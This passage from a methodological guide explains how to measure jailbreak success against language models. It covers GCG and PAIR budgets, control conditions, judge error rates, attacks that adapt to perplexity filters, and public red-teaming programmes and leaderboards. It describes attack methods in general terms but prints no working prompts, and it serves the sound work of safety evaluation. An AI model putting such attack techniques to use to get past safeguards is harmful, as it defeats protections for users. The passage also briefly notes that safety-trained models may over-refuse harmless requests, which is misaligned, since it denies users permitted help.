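Attacks use queries, samples and computation, and two attacks can use the same amount of one but very different amounts of another. Queries are messages to the target model, samples are the answers that the judge scores, and computation includes everything the attacker runs on other machines. By Beyer and colleagues' count, GCG with its usual settings runs the target 256,000 times per goal but gives the judge only one answer. PAIR uses up to 60 answers from the target and 60 from its attacking model. At 500 tokens per answer and one run per token, that is up to 60,000 model runs, about a quarter of GCG's total, but PAIR gives the judge up to 60 answers to score.

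A difference in the number of samples per request can by itself produce a large gap in ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a study that compared GCG with Generation Exploitation, an attack that leaves the request unchanged and varies how randomly the model picks its tokens. On Llama-2-13B-Chat, the study reported an ASR of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But it sampled 392 answers per request for Generation Exploitation and only one for GCG. They suggest that a fairer comparison would test 392 of the 500 suffixes that GCG produces during its search.

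The unit used to match the attacker's effort across settings depends on what limits the attacker. A company that suspends suspicious accounts limits queries, while someone attacking a downloaded model is limited mainly by computation. In either case, each setting should have the same number of judged answers, because each answer is another chance for the judge to make a mistake.

Any single budget is still arbitrary. Beyer and colleagues criticise papers for reporting one budget, typically the one that gives the highest ASR, and found that GCG can reach a substantial ASR with far fewer steps than usual. The remedy is to plot ASR against budget. Here are the points of such curves for an invented test of 200 goals:

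| Setting | 1 answer per goal | 10 answers | 100 answers | 1,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Optimised affix | 2% | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Reworded request | 6% | 13% | 19% | 23% |
| Free fluent prompt | 9% | 20% | 31% | 40% |
| Free tokens | 1% | 4% | 9% | 15% |

The ASR for affixes stops rising after 100 answers. More of the same search would probably not raise it, though a better search method might. The ASRs for rewording, free fluent prompts and free tokens are still rising at 1,000 answers, so their final values depend on where the evaluator stopped.

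### Adding controls

An attack that gets many tries can succeed even if its optimised text has no effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the 160 requests mentioned above to Llama-2-7B-Chat unaltered, 50 times each, with the randomness set high. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one answer as harmful. In the original comparison, the best of 17 jailbreaks reached 88% on this model, and most of the others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, and the 83% includes answers to requests that weren't really harmful. Even so, the result is a good reason to send the plain request as many times as the attack sends its prompts.

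Four versions of the token search would separate the effect of the request from the effect of the optimisation:

| | With the request | Without the request |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised tokens | Affix attack | Free-token attack |
| Random tokens | Effect of repeating a cluttered request | False alarms by the judge |

Each version should have the same number of added tokens and judged answers, and the two optimised versions should use the same search and starting tokens. Comparing the affix attack with the free-token attack then shows the effect of the request, and comparing optimised with random tokens shows the effect of the search.

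The software also has to stay the same. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with different reasonable choices of chat template, token filter and numerical precision. ASR ranged from 71% to 85% with a system prompt and fell to 47% without one. In another experiment, mishandling an invisible space token reduced GCG's ASR on Llama-2-7B-Chat by 28%. They also found that widely used versions of GCG often fail to exclude sequences that no user could type. They recommend storing each candidate as ordinary text during the search, which would also solve this problem for free-token attacks.

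### Adapting the attacks to the defence

If the product has a filter, the attacks should be allowed to take it into account, since attacks that ignore a defence can make it look far stronger than it is. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* does this with an exact rule for which prompts are allowed. The researchers counted how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text, and computed perplexity from the counts. A prompt is allowed only if every stretch of eight tokens has a perplexity below 38,276. All the attacks search for prompts that satisfy this rule. Because the perplexity is computed without the target model, the rule is the same for every model.

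The threshold is lenient enough to admit optimised suffixes, so it doesn't define fluent text. A stricter threshold comes closer to doing so but excludes more ordinary messages. On Llama-2-7B, with 50 HarmBench requests, the strongest attack reached an ASR of 62% when the filter let through 99.9% of ordinary text, and about 25% at most when it let through 95%. The lenient threshold rejected only 0.3% of the HarmBench requests in English, but 29% of their German translations and 69% of the Finnish ones, so an evaluator who used it to define the admissible set would leave out most attacks in Finnish.

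The researchers also tried a filter based on the target model's own perplexity. The ASR was again 62%, but the median attack needed about 4.5 times as much computation, measured in floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). They regard this as a false sense of robustness, because the working prompts still exist and only take more computation to find. The increase still matters to an attacker with limited computing power. A curve of ASR against computation would show both the increase and the unchanged final ASR.

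### Scoring a test of 200 goals

Suppose the evaluator runs all five settings on 200 goals, with 1,000 judged answers per goal in each setting, and confirms the successes. The "any setting" result counts a goal as broken if at least one setting broke it.

| Setting | Goals broken | ASR | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4 | 2% | 1–5% |
| Optimised affix | 10 | 5% | 3–9% |
| Reworded request | 46 | 23% | 18–29% |
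| Free fluent prompt | 80 | 40% | 33–47% |
| Free tokens | 30 | 15% | 11–21% |
| Any setting | 96 | 48% | 41–55% |

These are Wilson intervals. With p as the measured rate, n as the number of goals and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the limits are

[p + z²/(2n) ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

The more familiar formula, p ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly when p is near zero. If an attack broke none of the 200 goals, that formula would give an interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's would give 0% to 1.9%.

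The intervals are calculated as if the goals were an independent random sample of a larger population. Near-duplicate goals make the intervals too narrow. If the 200 goals were really 40 goals in five versions each, and the five versions of a goal always succeeded or failed together, the interval for 48% would be 33–63%.

Each result supports a limited claim:

| Result | Supported | Not supported |
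|---|---|---|
| Affix, 5% | This suffix search breaks about one goal in 20 at this budget | The model resists 95% of jailbreaks |
| Rewording, 23% | The model often refuses a request but answers the same request in other words | The model is safe for the other 77% of goals |
| Free fluent prompt, 40% | Readable prompts exist that reach 80 of the goals | An ordinary user would find those prompts quickly |
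| Free tokens, 15% | Safety training fails to cover some unreadable prompts | Attackers are likely to use such prompts |
| Any setting, 48% | At least 96 of the goals are vulnerable | The other 104 are safe |

Comparing two settings goal by goal is more precise than comparing their intervals, because both were tested on the same goals. Suppose rewording also succeeded on seven of the ten goals where an affix succeeded. Then only rewording succeeded on 39 goals, and only an affix succeeded on three. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 12 to 24.

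The overlap between settings can also reveal search errors. The union contains 16 goals that the free fluent prompts didn't break. Suppose rewording broke six of these and free tokens broke the other ten. The free fluent search could have sent the same reworded requests, so it missed working prompts for at least those six goals.

The union is still only a lower bound on vulnerability. The searches may have missed successful prompts within their own settings, and nobody tried long conversations, images or most languages. The share of vulnerable goals could even be 90%, well above the interval's upper end of 55%, because the interval estimates only how often these five attacks would succeed on many more goals of the same kind.

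The union also had 5,000 answers per goal, five times as many as any one setting. The evaluator could test whether the variety of attacks helped by giving the free fluent search all 5,000 answers. Combining settings also adds up the judge's false alarms. If the judge wrongly counted 2% of goals as broken in each of the five settings, independently, the union would wrongly count almost 10% of goals as broken, so the evaluator should confirm successes before combining them.

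None of the intervals covers errors by the judge. For an attack that gets one answer per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected ASR as

E(ASR) = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. In their example, two models both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. One model still gets an expected ASR of 46% and the other 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on them. They therefore recommend reporting the judge's error rates separately for each model and attack.

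### How institutions test safeguards

Several organisations now fix the goals and vary the prompts much more widely than a suffix search does. The MLCommons consortium, for example, has extended its AILuminate safety benchmarks to jailbreaks. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 requests to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then transformed by known jailbreaks. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a difference of 7.57 percentage points that they call the Resilience Gap.

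The unaltered requests provide a control that many studies lack. Maple and colleagues also report results by type of attack, with the rate of unsafe answers ranging from about 12% for the least effective types to 36% for role play and templates. But the overall rate is an average across 11 attacks, so it doesn't show for how many goals at least one attack worked. If exactly one of the 11 attacks worked for each goal, the average would be only 9%, although every goal was vulnerable. The attacks also don't adapt to the model.

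Three models gave fewer unsafe answers to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. This is a hardness inversion, since a real attacker could have sent the plain request. Maple and colleagues suggest that the models may have failed to understand the altered prompts or recognised them as jailbreaks, or that the judge may have misread the answers.

Their judge wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers in a human-labelled set and missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones. By the formula above, a judge with these error rates should flag at least 37.9% of answers even if all are safe. In the benchmark, it flagged 18.65% under attack. The judge must therefore have raised false alarms far less often on the benchmark's answers than on the labelled ones, so nobody can use the published error rates to correct the score. Maple and colleagues say the absolute rates aren't precise estimates, and they withhold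 each model's results by type of harm because they can't yet give adequate margins of error.

They also warn against comparing the gap with the 19.8 points in version 0.5, because the models, requests, attacks and judge have all changed. The requests aren't a random sample, because the team chose mainly ones that most of 12 models had answered safely but at least two had not.

The UK's AI Security Institute measures how much effort a jailbreak takes. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of harmful request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours, and adds that every system tested was still vulnerable in some way. A test that recorded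 only whether experts could jailbreak the models would have given the same result for both.

The effort needed for a jailbreak also depends heavily on the harmful request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. A report that gives effort in hours therefore needs to state which requests it covers and how skilled the testers were.

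Anthropic pays outside testers to attack its classifiers, which screen a model's conversations for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a programme in which testers can use any prompts but have to find one strategy that gets detailed answers to eight fixed questions. An answer succeeds if it scores at least half as much as an answer from a model without safeguards. Testers also report how long they worked. The programme is a good way to find serious weaknesses, but eight questions are too few to measure a success rate precisely. Requiring all eight answers is also strict, since a real attacker may need only one.

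FAR.AI's leaderboard combines a fixed list of goals with an estimate of cost. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used 360 goals involving weapons and cyberattacks. They assembled 1,000 jailbreaks at random from a set of known techniques, and an expert assembled another 500 from the same set. They called a jailbreak universal if it worked on more than 75% of the goals in at least one of five subject areas.

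| Model | Universal, random (of 1,000) | Universal, expert (of 500) | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | No estimate, only a lower limit |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | No estimate, only a lower limit |

On Grok 4.5, 6% of the random jailbreaks and 77% of the expert's were universal. Both sets used the same techniques, goals and judge, so the difference comes from how well the expert chose and combined the techniques. A skilled attacker might therefore spend much less than the table suggests.

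*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By Wilson's formula, if 1,000 random attempts turn up no universal jailbreak, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 260. The cost limit also applies only to this search method. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target model, such as GCG, because running them on so many goals would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models.

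### Warning signs in a published score

A reader can often spot a misleading score from the way a study reports it:

- The study calls a model robust to jailbreaks, but its attacks changed only an affix.
- It gives an ASR without an interval, or tests a selection of goals without saying how it chose them.
- It doesn't report how often the plain requests succeed when repeated as many times as the attack.
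- It compares attacks that had different numbers of judged answers, or reports only one budget.
- An attack with more freedom scores lower than a restricted one, and the study treats this as evidence of robustness.
- The attack fails on the new defence, and the study doesn't show that the same code succeeds on an undefended model.
- The attacks took no account of the defence.
- It averages the results of several attacks without saying how many goals at least one of them broke.
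- It uses a single judge and nobody has checked the judge on the attack and model in question. When Beyer and colleagues compared two common judges on 5.3 million answers, the difference between them varied by up to 25% for specific attacks and up to 24% across models.
- It reports fewer harmful answers after safety training but not whether the model now refuses more harmless requests.
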